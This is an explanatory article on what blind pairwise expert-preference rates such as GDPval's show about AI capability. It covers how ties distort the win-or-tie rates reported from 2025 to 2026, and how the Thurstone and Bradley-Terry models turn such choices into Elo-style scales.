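# What pairwise expert preference rates can and cannot tell us about AI capability

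## What is a blind comparison with experts, and what have AI models scored?

A blind pairwise comparison is a way to grade work that has no single correct form. A grader sees a task and two pieces of work done for it, without being told who made each, and decides which is better or calls a tie. Since 2025, AI companies have used this method to compare their models with human professionals. One piece comes from a model and the other from an experienced professional, and the grader works in the same profession. The company then reports how often graders preferred the model's work.

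The main test of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. At the time, the best model won or tied just under half of its comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting a win-or-tie rate of about 85%. People who say AI has reached "parity with experts" usually cite results like these.

### Why graders compare instead of using an answer key

Most AI benchmarks resemble exams. Each question has a known answer, and a program checks whether the model's answer matches it. That works for multiple-choice physics or competition mathematics, but not for a sales presentation or a nursing care plan, because two good care plans can differ in almost every sentence and no answer key could list all the acceptable ones. Correctness is part of the quality of such work, but expert graders also weigh structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance, as Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues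 (2025) note in *GDPval*, the paper that describes the test.

An alternative to a comparison is a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the announcement of GDPval, the people who wrote the tasks also wrote rubrics to make the grading more consistent. A rubric covers only what its author anticipated, while a grader making a comparison can respond to anything on the page, including mistakes nobody foresaw.

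The drawback is that the verdict is relative to the work the human professional handed in. The verdict can be the same whether both pieces of work are excellent or neither is fit to send to a client.

A deliverable is the finished work handed in for a task, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. A preference rate is the share of comparisons in which graders favor the model's deliverable. The two common versions are the win rate, which counts only the model's outright wins, and the win-or-tie rate, which also counts ties. Parity means that graders favor the model's work as often as the expert's.

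If a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40, it is at parity with the experts, but its win rate is 40% and its win-or-tie rate is 60%. With the same number of ties, a win-or-tie rate of 50% means the model won 30 comparisons and lost 50, so graders clearly favored the humans. A preference rate is therefore hard to interpret without a note on ties, and the GDPval figures have appeared both as win rates and as win-or-tie rates.

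### How GDPval works

The name comes from gross domestic product. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the occupations in each with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks were digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. They include software developers, lawyers, registered nurses, pharmacists and private detectives.

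OpenAI then recruited people from those occupations to write the tasks. Applicants needed at least four years of experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten were accepted, and those who were had an average of 14 years of experience. Each writer wrote a request like those that come up in the job, attached any files it needed, and supplied a deliverable based on real work. Every task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. One reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could complete the task with the material provided.

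The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The scores in the paper come from a "gold subset" of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for this subset. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues show one of these tasks on their 2026 poster for *GDPval*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. The request is addressed to a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where incoming members and prospects can stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierge team manages the reservations, and the concierge must write a PDF standard operating procedure that takes a colleague through a reservation step by step with screenshots. It should be easy to follow, professionally branded and suitable for both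 print and screen. The request comes with two Word files, one listing the steps and one containing the screenshots.

The human deliverable is a PDF. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, received the same request and the same two files and produced its own PDF. The grader, an expert in the occupation, opens the request, the reference files and both PDFs, marks the model's version as better than, as good as or worse than the other, and writes a justification. Suppose the model's version has every step in the right order but one screenshot runs off the page, while the human version looks cleaner but leaves out a step. The grader has to decide which fault matters more to a concierge team, and the decision counts in the score as a single win, tie or loss.

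Experts spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a given task, more than a quarter of the time it would take to do the work. Across all the grading, a comparison took over an hour on average. Because a model gives a different answer each time it runs and graders have different tastes, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt every task three times and gave each attempt to three graders. That makes nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model, or roughly a full-time working year of grading for each model.

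Blinding is meant to keep graders' opinions of AI from affecting their verdicts, but in GDPval it was only partial. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders could probably learn to recognize these signs after a few dozen deliverables. A correct guess might bias the verdict for or against the model, and the paper does not test how often graders guessed correctly.

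### The scores from 2025 to 2026

The top model in the 2025 paper was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Its win-or-tie rate was 47.6%, meaning that graders rated that share of its deliverables as better than or as good as the human ones. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which does not fit this figure. OpenAI wrote "just under half" in its announcement.

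Scores varied widely around the average. The strongest models came close to parity with the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did poorly. Models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their scores fell steadily as tasks got longer.

OpenAI published its next figure in December 2025. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), it called GPT-5.2 Thinking its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level", because the model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons. An appendix to the announcement shows that the model won 49.8% outright when ties were allowed. A row marked "no ties" puts its win rate at 61.0%. OpenAI does not explain that row, but dropping the ties would give about 63%, so graders probably had to pick a side. If so, the comparisons that would have been ties split almost evenly between the model and the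 experts.

These figures support more than parity on the definition above. Graders favored GPT-5.2 Thinking in 49.8% of comparisons and the human in 29.1%. The figures also show how much it matters whether ties are counted. GPT-5 won 35.5% outright and won or tied 38.8%, so about 3% were ties, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The win-or-tie rate rose by 32 points between the two models, and more than half of that rise came from ties. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase in ties. Better deliverables may be harder to tell from the expert's, and the instructions or the pool of graders may also have changed.

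The 2025 paper also appears to mislabel a score. Its table on cost savings gives GPT-5 a "win rate" of 39.0%, defined as the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the human's, but the December figures suggest that 39.0% is the win-or-tie rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, takes its GDPval results from a public leaderboard that lists both rates, and its chart shows the win rate by default. The same model can therefore look a good deal weaker there than in OpenAI's own announcement.

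The ICLR poster reports a combined win and tie rate of roughly 74% for the top model and places several models above the "50% parity line". The poster text doesn't name the top model, but its score matches the 74.1% that OpenAI gave for GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2. When ties count, 50% is a generous threshold for parity, as the worked example shows. On the poster, the updated models "match or exceed" expert quality in pairwise preferences, while the conference version of *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) keeps the earlier statement that the best models are "approaching" it.

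OpenAI reported a win-or-tie rate of 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 (*Introducing GPT-5.4*) and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April (*Introducing GPT-5.5*). The April table also lists 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version of GPT-5.5, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard model. Differences of two or three points at this level probably do not mean much.

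| Date | Model | Win rate (ties not counted) | Win-or-tie rate | Graders, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | not given in the text | 47.6% | experts from the occupation |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 | 35.5% | 38.8% | experts from the occupation |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 70.9% | "expert human judges" |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 74.1% | not stated separately |
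| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | not given | 83.0% | not stated |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | not given | 84.9% | not stated |

For the two highest scores in the table, OpenAI did not say who did the grading, how many tasks it covered or how many comparisons ended in ties. The company has an automated grader, a model trained to predict the experts' verdicts, but said in 2025 that it was not reliable enough to replace them. Human experts probably graded the 2026 models as well, since OpenAI reports the 83.0% directly beside GPT-5.2's 70.9%, but this is an assumption. If ties made up as large a share for GPT-5.5 as they did for GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.5's outright win rate would be around 64%.

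The rows also differ in how the models were set up. GPT-5.2 Thinking had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2. These differences explain part of the gain, but the trend is steep enough that they are unlikely to explain all of it.

### OpenAI stops reporting the rate

GPT-5.5's 84.9% is the last score of this kind in OpenAI's flagship announcements through September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the next generation in July, lists a different measure, GDPval-AA v2. In this variant, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a language model replaces the human grader. The results are given as Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 1,747.8, compared with 1,759.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,493.7 for GPT-5.5.

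None of these numbers can be converted into a share of comparisons won against professionals. The current version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, fixes its scale by setting another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. That score compares it with other models, not with a professional such as the concierge in Hawaii.

The table of professional benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its next flagship, covers office automation, web browsing and computer-aided design, but has no row for GDPval or its substitute, GDPval-AA. TechRepublic noted the omission in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026), and pointed out that it does not invalidate Astra's other results. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to feel that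 the era of artificial general intelligence had begun. OpenAI defines that term by whether AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and GDPval is the company's own test of such work.

OpenAI has not explained either change. One plausible reason is cost, since every score takes hours of expert time. Another is that a rate of 85% leaves little room to separate one strong model from the next. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this in 2025, writing that the test had no "upper limit" because stronger models could one day replace the human baseline. An Elo scale among models does much the same by comparing models with each other. It ranks new models well but, unlike the original rate, doesn't measure them against human experts.

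### From a preference to a claim of competence

Taken at face value, a score of 84.9% means graders preferred the professional's deliverable in about 15 out of 100 comparisons. Concluding from this that AI is as good as an expert requires two inferences.

Concluding that the preferred work is better means relying on the graders. They have to notice the errors that would matter in use, usually within an hour or two and without living with the consequences. They also have to avoid mistaking an attractive layout or a confident tone for accuracy. And their verdicts should not depend too heavily on who is grading, which is a concern because two GDPval experts agreed only about 71% of the time.

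Whether better work shows that a model is as competent as an expert depends on how well the tasks represent the expert's job. The test uses five tasks to represent all of a lawyer's work. It leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people. The model gets one attempt, and no client can ask for revisions. It also gets an unusually complete request. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled especially to work out the missing context. Professionals work out that context before they produce the deliverable. In OpenAI's example, a lawyer may have to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach.

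## How do the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models turn choices into a scale?

A preference rate records how often graders chose one deliverable over another, but it does not measure how good either one is. Estimating quality from these choices requires a model of how graders choose. Statisticians mostly use the Thurstone model or the Bradley-Terry model. Both assign each item an unobserved number, called its latent quality, and treat each choice as an unreliable indication of which item's number is higher. The Elo ratings that now rank AI models come from the Bradley-Terry model.

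### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Psychologists in the 1920s wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of a school essay. Louis Thurstone of the University of Chicago proposed a method in his 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens more than once does not always choose the same one, so the impression a specimen makes must vary. He gave each specimen a mean perceived quality and a spread around that mean, which he called its discriminal dispersion. A specimen that makes very different impressions on different people has a large dispersion.

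In this model, a grader who looks at item i forms an impression that varies normally around a mean μᵢ with standard deviation σᵢ. The same happens for item j, and the grader picks the item with the higher impression. The difference between two such impressions also varies normally. Its mean is μᵢ − μⱼ and its variance is σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2rσᵢσⱼ, where r is the correlation between the two impressions. Item i wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

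P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2rσᵢσⱼ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a z-score into a probability. A z of 0 gives 50%, and a z of 1 gives 84%.

The formula has too many unknowns for most data. Even if r is the same for every pair, Thurstone needed at least five specimens, which give ten observed proportions to solve for nine unknowns. He therefore set out five cases that assume more and more. Case I covers one person who judges each pair many times, and Case II lets a group of people stand in for that person. Case III sets r to zero, Case IV allows only small differences between the dispersions, and Case V makes them all equal:

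P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / (σ√2))

Today "the Thurstone model" usually means Case V. Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that the assumption of equal dispersions "should not be made without experimental test".

### The Bradley-Terry model

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the other model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength π and sets the odds of a win equal to the ratio of the strengths. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. With θ as the natural logarithm of the strength, the model has two equivalent forms:

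P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes more than twenty arguments that lead to this formula. One of the simplest assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1. The logarithms of the odds therefore add, as distances along a line do. Each item then has a position θ on a line, and the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their positions. Solving for the probability gives the formula above.

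The Bradley-Terry model also follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, removing options from a menu doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the remaining ones. If a grader choosing among ten reports would pick A 20% of the time and B 10% of the time, then the same grader choosing between only A and B must pick A twice as often as B. If we define each item's strength πᵢ as its share of choices from the full menu, the probability of picking i over j is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

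Bradley-Terry is also a Thurstone model with a different kind of noise. If impressions follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the Bradley-Terry formula gives exactly the chance that i's impression is higher. Hamilton and colleagues trace a psychological interpretation of this to work from 1967. A grader who averages many small impressions would produce roughly normal noise, while one who goes by the strongest impression would typically produce Gumbel noise.

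In practice the two models give similar results. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, and Thurstone's Case V predicts 85.3%. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which introduces statistical software for such data, describes the two models' estimates as nearly identical and uses Bradley-Terry partly because it is easier to compute. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017), however, finds that the shape of the noise can significantly affect the statistical inference of the strengths. For the preference rates in this field, the choice between the two models matters much less than the assumptions they share.

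### What a rate of 84.9% becomes

An Elo rating is θ in different units. A gap of D points gives a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Conversely, the gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds of winning.

OpenAI reported a rate of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 on GDPval, counting ties as wins. In the Bradley-Terry model, that rate corresponds to odds of 5.6 to 1, or a gap of 300 Elo points. In Thurstone's model, it corresponds to a z-score of 1.03. An Elo gap of 148 corresponds to odds of 2.3 to 1, or a win rate of about 70%.

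| Preference rate | Odds | Elo gap | Thurstone z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 70 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 147 | 0.52 |
| 84.9% | 5.6 to 1 | 300 | 1.03 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 512 | 1.64 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 798 | 2.33 |

The same increase in preference rate adds more points as the rate approaches 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 70 points, while going from 95% to 99% adds almost 290, and a model that never lost would have an infinite rating. A few verdicts can therefore change a very strong model's rating by a large amount.

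The scale measures quality gaps in units of the graders' noise. Case V divides the gap by σ√2, so the data show only how large the gap is relative to the scatter of the graders' impressions. Suppose the files from GPT-5.5 and the professionals stay the same, but the graders are in a hurry and their impressions scatter twice as widely. The z falls from 1.03 to 0.52, the rate from 84.9% to about 70%, and the Elo gap from 300 to about 150. More careful graders, with half the original noise, would produce a rate of 98%. Noise pulls every rate toward 50%, so hasty grading raises a weak model's rate and lowers a strong model's.

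In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone proposed defining the unit for the whole scale as the spread of impressions of one standard specimen. A 300-point gap from one group of graders is therefore in different units from a 300-point gap from another, unless both groups judge equally consistently.

The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every rating leaves the gaps between ratings unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), a review of the field, points out that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. The data therefore can't be used to identify the rating at which work becomes competent.

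The publisher of the ratings has to choose a reference point. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets one AI model at 1600. The previous version of GDPval-AA may have had a human reference point. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki page and so a weak source, it placed the professionals' deliverables at about 1000. If so, GPT-5.5's rating of 1,493.7 would predict that it beats the professionals about 94% of the time. OpenAI reported only 84.9%, even counting ties as wins. The two tests use different judges, so their points need not be the same size.

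### Fitting many ratings at once

With two items, the rating gap is the preference rate converted to another scale. With many items, one set of ratings has to account for all the pairs together, and it is usually fitted by maximum likelihood. For any set of ratings, the model gives a probability for every verdict in the data, and a computer adjusts the ratings until the product of those probabilities is as large as possible. In Bradley-Terry, each item's expected number of wins then equals its actual number. Hamilton and colleagues show that, for a given schedule of comparisons, the fitted ratings depend only on each item's total wins. A win over the leader therefore counts no more than a win over the weakest item.

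Cattelan fitted Thurstone's model to a survey in which 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics compared six foreign universities in pairs and said where they would rather spend a semester. With Stockholm fixed at zero, London was rated 0.98, Paris 0.56 and Barcelona 0.33. These ratings imply that 66% of students prefer London to Paris, which matches the actual share if each "no preference" counts as half a vote for each side. For London against Stockholm, the model predicts 84% and the actual share was 86%. The model is less accurate on near-ties. More students chose St. Gallen than Barcelona, 144 to 134, but the fitted ratings put Barcelona slightly ahead.

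Neither basic model allows ties. The common fix is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as Scale AI, a company that runs leaderboards, does. In P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper's 1967 model, a grader declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. The chance that i wins outright becomes πᵢ / (πᵢ + νπⱼ), where a larger ν means a higher threshold. Roger Davidson's 1970 model instead adds a tie term proportional to √(πᵢπⱼ), which makes ties most common between equals and keeps the odds of a win against a loss at πᵢ to πⱼ.

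The treatment of ties matters for GDPval. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 Thinking won 49.8% of its comparisons, tied 21.1% and lost 29.1%. Counting ties as wins puts it 155 Elo points above the professionals. The gap is 93 points under Davidson's model, 77 under Rao and Kupper's, and 73 if each tie counts as half a win. Counting only outright wins puts GPT-5.2 Thinking one point below the professionals.

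Rao and Kupper's model also predicts the win rate if graders had to choose a winner every time, since their threshold would then be zero. For GPT-5.2 Thinking it predicts 60.9%, close to the 61.0% in OpenAI's unexplained "no ties" row. One match is weak evidence, and splitting the ties evenly would give 60.4%, but the match fits the idea that graders call a tie when they can barely see a difference. If GPT-5.5 had the same share of ties, Rao and Kupper's model would reduce its 300 points to about 200.

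### What the models assume about graders

In their simple forms, both models assume five things about the people who make the choices, and each assumption is doubtful when those people are expert graders.

For both models to hold, quality has to lie along a single line. A grader of the concierge's PDF cares whether every step is there and whether the document looks professional, and the deciding factor can change from one comparison to the next. On a single line, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A has to beat C at least 70% of the time. Cattelan notes that people systematically break this kind of rule when different aspects of the items decide different comparisons, and in the extreme case they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of ratings can represent.

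Both models fit one scale for all graders. In the Vienna data, good French raised a student's rating of Paris by 0.65, more than the average gap between London and Paris. Likewise, one lawyer may want a memo that lists every risk, while another wants a single page with a recommendation. The fitted rating is then an average that may describe neither of them. Thurstone thought it safe to pool people "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices". A group would be split in this way if some graders recognized AI writing and disliked it. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a leaderboard of 27 AI models with more than 20,000 participants, partly accounts for differences between graders by adding demographic groups to a Bradley-Terry model that uses Davidson's method for ties.

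The verdicts have to be independent. In the 2025 design for GDPval, all nine verdicts on a model's work for one task compare it with the same human deliverable. If that deliverable is weak, all nine will tend to favor the model. If all 1,980 verdicts were independent, a rate of 84.9% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the nine verdicts on each task always agreed, there would in effect be only 220 verdicts, and the margin would be 4.7 points. The actual margin is somewhere between these two figures.

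The noise in judgments has to be the same for every item. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, imagined two specimens, B and C, with the same mean quality, both better than a third, A. Judges agree closely about A and B but disagree widely about C. B might then beat A 90% or 95% of the time, while C beats A only 70% or 80% of the time, despite B and C having equal means. He doubted that English compositions were uniform enough to meet this assumption. Business documents probably aren't either, since a completed form leaves less room for opinion than a marketing strategy. AI models may also differ in how much their work varies between attempts.

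Finally, an item's perceived quality must not depend on what it is compared with. A grader may notice that the human PDF skips a step only because the model's PDF includes it. If both PDFs had skipped the step, the human one would have seemed complete. Thurstone discussed two milder effects. A grader in a generous mood rates both specimens higher, and an unusually fine specimen can make the other look worse. The original GDPval compares models only with professionals, so its data can't be used to measure such effects.

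### When to use a scale, and how to test it

When one AI model is compared with one human baseline, the scale adds no information to the preference rate. Converting 84.9% to 300 Elo points only changes the units. The statistical model has one unknown gap to fit to one observed rate, so it fits perfectly whatever the graders chose, and the comparisons cannot contradict it.

The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models become useful when there are many systems and some pairs have not been compared directly. OpenAI's April 2026 table gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a win-or-tie rate of 67.3% against the same professionals that GPT-5.5 faced. If Bradley-Terry holds, dividing GPT-5.5's odds against the professionals by Gemini's gives the odds that GPT-5.5 beats Gemini, which works out to a win rate of about 73%. OpenAI did not publish a direct comparison of the two systems, and such a test could prove the prediction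 wrong.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website that depends on predictions like this. Members of the public vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots, and an algorithm picks which models to pair so that the rankings settle quickly. By September 2024 the site had 129 models, but only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had votes. Bradley-Terry ratings can still place all 129 on one list, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them and no group of models wins every comparison with the rest.

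Such lists can look more exact than they are. In the example output of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the site's open-source ranking code, OpenAI's o3 sits 1.3 points above a version of ChatGPT-4o, but each score has a margin of error of more than 6 points. The gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of 50.2% for o3. Rankings also depend on the method of calculation. The traditional chess system updates ratings after each game, and the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on research that found that system's rankings depend heavily on how users configure it. The researchers consider Bradley-Terry, which has no such settings, potentially the best option for large datasets with comparisons spread evenly across models.

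A test of fit needs at least three items, because three items give three pairwise rates while the model has only two gaps to adjust. The analyst compares the predicted rates with the observed ones. Revelle warns in the documentation for a Thurstone scaling program that its index of fit needs careful interpretation. The index shows a practically perfect fit for 100 random orderings, which contain no information, because every observed rate is close to 50%, the model predicts 50%, and the errors are tiny compared with the rates.

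Predicting votes that the model has not seen is a stricter test. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted 30 versions of these models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes, a fifth of which were ties. The standard tie models were too simple and were off by more than 10% on ties, so Ameli and colleagues let the threshold vary from pair to pair. Their largest version, with 3,225 parameters, fitted the data best, but it had started to fit noise. In a separate test, they fitted the models to 90% of the votes and predicted the rest. The largest version had an average error of 55.8, slightly worse than the 52.8 of Rao and Kupper's original model, which had 130 parameters. A version with 1,419 parameters did much better than either, with an average error of 32.7.

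### The case for an approximate scale

Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct," and for measurement he asked only that impressions behave as though they were spaced along a line. The models do fairly well by that standard. In the comparison by Ameli and colleagues, the top chatbots kept their ranks under every version of the model examined, while lower-ranked ones shifted. Hamilton and colleagues add an argument that doesn't depend on psychology. Among all the sets of probabilities that reproduce each item's number of wins, Bradley-Terry has the highest entropy, meaning roughly that it adds the least information beyond the win totals. One can therefore use it to summarize the results without believing that anyone chooses the way Luce or Thurstone described.

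These models have been used longest in education. Thurstone developed his law with scales for handwriting and English composition in mind, and in the 1990s Alastair Pollitt introduced comparative judgment to British exam boards, which used it to check whether their A-levels were equally demanding. The boards had different papers and mark schemes, but an examiner could still compare two scripts directly and say which was better.

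In late 2009, Pollitt and the company TAG Developments began a trial of the method on children's writing, in which 54 judges compared 1,000 primary school scripts. After 16 judgments of each script, the scale's reliability was 0.96, where 1 would mean that chance played no part in the scores. About nine judgments per script were enough for 0.93. These figures are very high for essay grading, but they are probably somewhat inflated because the software paired each script with others of similar estimated quality, so luck in the early rounds influenced later pairings. Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello have questioned how much of the reported reliability comes from this procedure.

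Even taken at face value, the school results are better evidence for ranking many items than for claiming parity. Each script was compared with many others, so the judges' inconsistencies could show up and partly cancel out. High reliability means only that a scale is consistent, and judges who all overrate neat handwriting would produce a very reliable scale. An exam board that wants a pass mark has to set it using outside information, for example by mixing in scripts whose grades it already knows. In GDPval, the only fixed point of comparison for each task is one professional's deliverable, and the preference rate does not measure how good that deliverable is.

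## What does a 50 percent preference rate mean?

If graders prefer a model's work to a professional's in half of all comparisons, the two may be equally good. The same rate could also come from a model that does excellent work on half the tasks and useless work on the rest, or from graders who choose at random. Telling these cases apart requires data beyond the rate itself. If ties count as successes, a model equal to the professional would score above 50 percent whenever some comparisons end in ties.

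### Three ways to reach 50%

Take a test built like GDPval, with nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks, and suppose for now that nobody calls a tie.

If the model and the professional are equally good on every task, each verdict is close to a coin toss. About half the tasks end 5–4 one way or the other. A 9–0 result in either direction has a 1 in 256 chance, so it should happen about once in the whole test.

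Now suppose the model writes better reports than the professionals but can't build a working spreadsheet, and half the tasks are reports and half are spreadsheets. It wins 110 tasks 9–0 and loses the other 110 tasks 0–9. An employer could benefit a lot from this model by giving it only the reports, but would gain nothing from sorting the tasks for the evenly matched model.

Graders who guessed without opening the files would also put the model at 50%, and their verdicts would split 5–4 about as often as if the work were equally good. Results for each task can therefore reveal a model that does well on some tasks and badly on others, but they can't distinguish equal work from careless grading. To detect careless grading, the test needs some pairs in which one version is known to be better. The organizers could take the concierge's reservation guide from GDPval, delete two steps, and pair it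 with the intact version. Careful graders would nearly always choose the intact guide, while graders who guessed would choose it about half the time.

GDPval's results for weaker models suggest that graders were not guessing when a model's work was poor. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had a rate of 12.5%, while random verdicts would have put it near 50%. Graders may still come close to guessing when both deliverables are good, since experts agreed with each other most often about the less capable models. The paper breaks the rates down by sector, occupation, file type and task length, but does not show how the nine verdicts split on individual tasks. Rates fell as tasks got longer, so each model's average must partly reflect uneven performance across tasks.

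### Where parity lies when ties count

Let t be the share of comparisons that end in a tie. Two equally good experts split the rest evenly, so each wins (1 − t)/2 of the comparisons outright. The win-or-tie rate of each is then

(1 − t)/2 + t = 50% + t/2

If two equally good experts tie 15% of the time, each wins 42.5% of the comparisons and wins or ties 57.5%. Each can then truthfully claim to match or beat the other more than half the time. On a chart that counts only outright wins, such as the one Epoch AI shows by default, equally good experts score below 50%.

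OpenAI published enough detail in December 2025 to work out the parity line for three models:

| Model | Won | Tied | Win-or-tie rate | Parity line | Distance from parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 38.8% | 51.7% | 13 points below |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 10 points above |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 74.1% | 57.1% | 17 points above |

GPT-5.2 Thinking is above parity, but by half as much as it would be if parity were 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 Thinking by only 3 points on the win-or-tie rate, but by 7 when each model is measured from its own parity line, because a larger share of Pro's wins and ties are outright wins.

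OpenAI gave no tie share for later models, but the formula can be rearranged to find how many ties would reduce a score to parity. For the 84.9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5, about 70% of comparisons would have to be ties, which is hard to believe. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 67.3% would require 35%, which is more than in any of the published splits but possible. Claude Opus 4.1, the top model in the original GDPval paper, scored 47.6%, which is below parity whatever its tie share was. With 15% ties, it would have been 10 points short of parity, rather than the 2 points implied by placing parity at 50%.

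The instructions to graders also affect the rate. If graders may call a tie only when they see no difference at all, ties will be rare. If they must call a tie whenever the difference wouldn't matter to a client, ties might reach 40% for the same work, and two equal experts would each win or tie 70% of the time.

Counting each tie as half a win makes parity 50% for any number of ties. Subtracting losses from wins instead makes parity zero. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), a comparison of AI systems that answer doctors' questions, reports win differences alongside win rates. Its win rates would be easy to misread on their own. OE, a specialist medical system, won 45.0% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5 on accuracy but still came out ahead, because GPT-5.5 won fewer.

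### Comparing humans with humans

Once the tie share is known, the formula gives the score an expert would get against an equal expert. It doesn't show whether the person who wrote the human deliverable is equal to others in the profession. To find that out, several professionals would have to do each task and graders would have to compare their deliverables with each other, under the same blind conditions used for the model's.

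If professionals were drawn at random from one pool and compared with each other, they would average 50% by symmetry, with ties counted as half. Only the share of ties would be informative. In GDPval, however, the person who wrote the request also produced the human deliverable, so a comparison between these task writers and other professionals would not necessarily give 50%.

Task authors have some advantages over a colleague who sees only the finished request. They know what they meant by it, and they based it on work they had done. According to the poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, they also revised their tasks at each of three review stages. If such colleagues scored 40% against the authors, a model that scored 50% against the same authors would be better than the typical colleague. But authors may also have reused old work without much care, and colleagues might score 60% against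 them. The same model would then be weaker than the typical colleague.

Patwardhan and colleagues report no such comparison, and their paper does not mention any colleague who did one of the tasks.

A control of this kind would be affordable by GDPval's standards. At the paper's average of 404 minutes per task, one extra human deliverable for each of the 220 tasks would take about 1,500 hours and cost about $79,000 at median wages. Three verdicts on each pair would add at least 660 hours. The total is roughly the expert time OpenAI already spends grading a single model, and the result could be reused for every later model.

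In *Position*, a paper on human baselines in AI evaluation, Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue that comparisons between humans and AI mean little unless researchers collect the human results more rigorously and describe them more openly, and they offer a checklist for doing so. The conference version of GDPval adds an appendix on how OpenAI recruited, trained and paid its experts, but a fuller description of the baseline can't replace a second human deliverable.

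### Which professional is the comparison?

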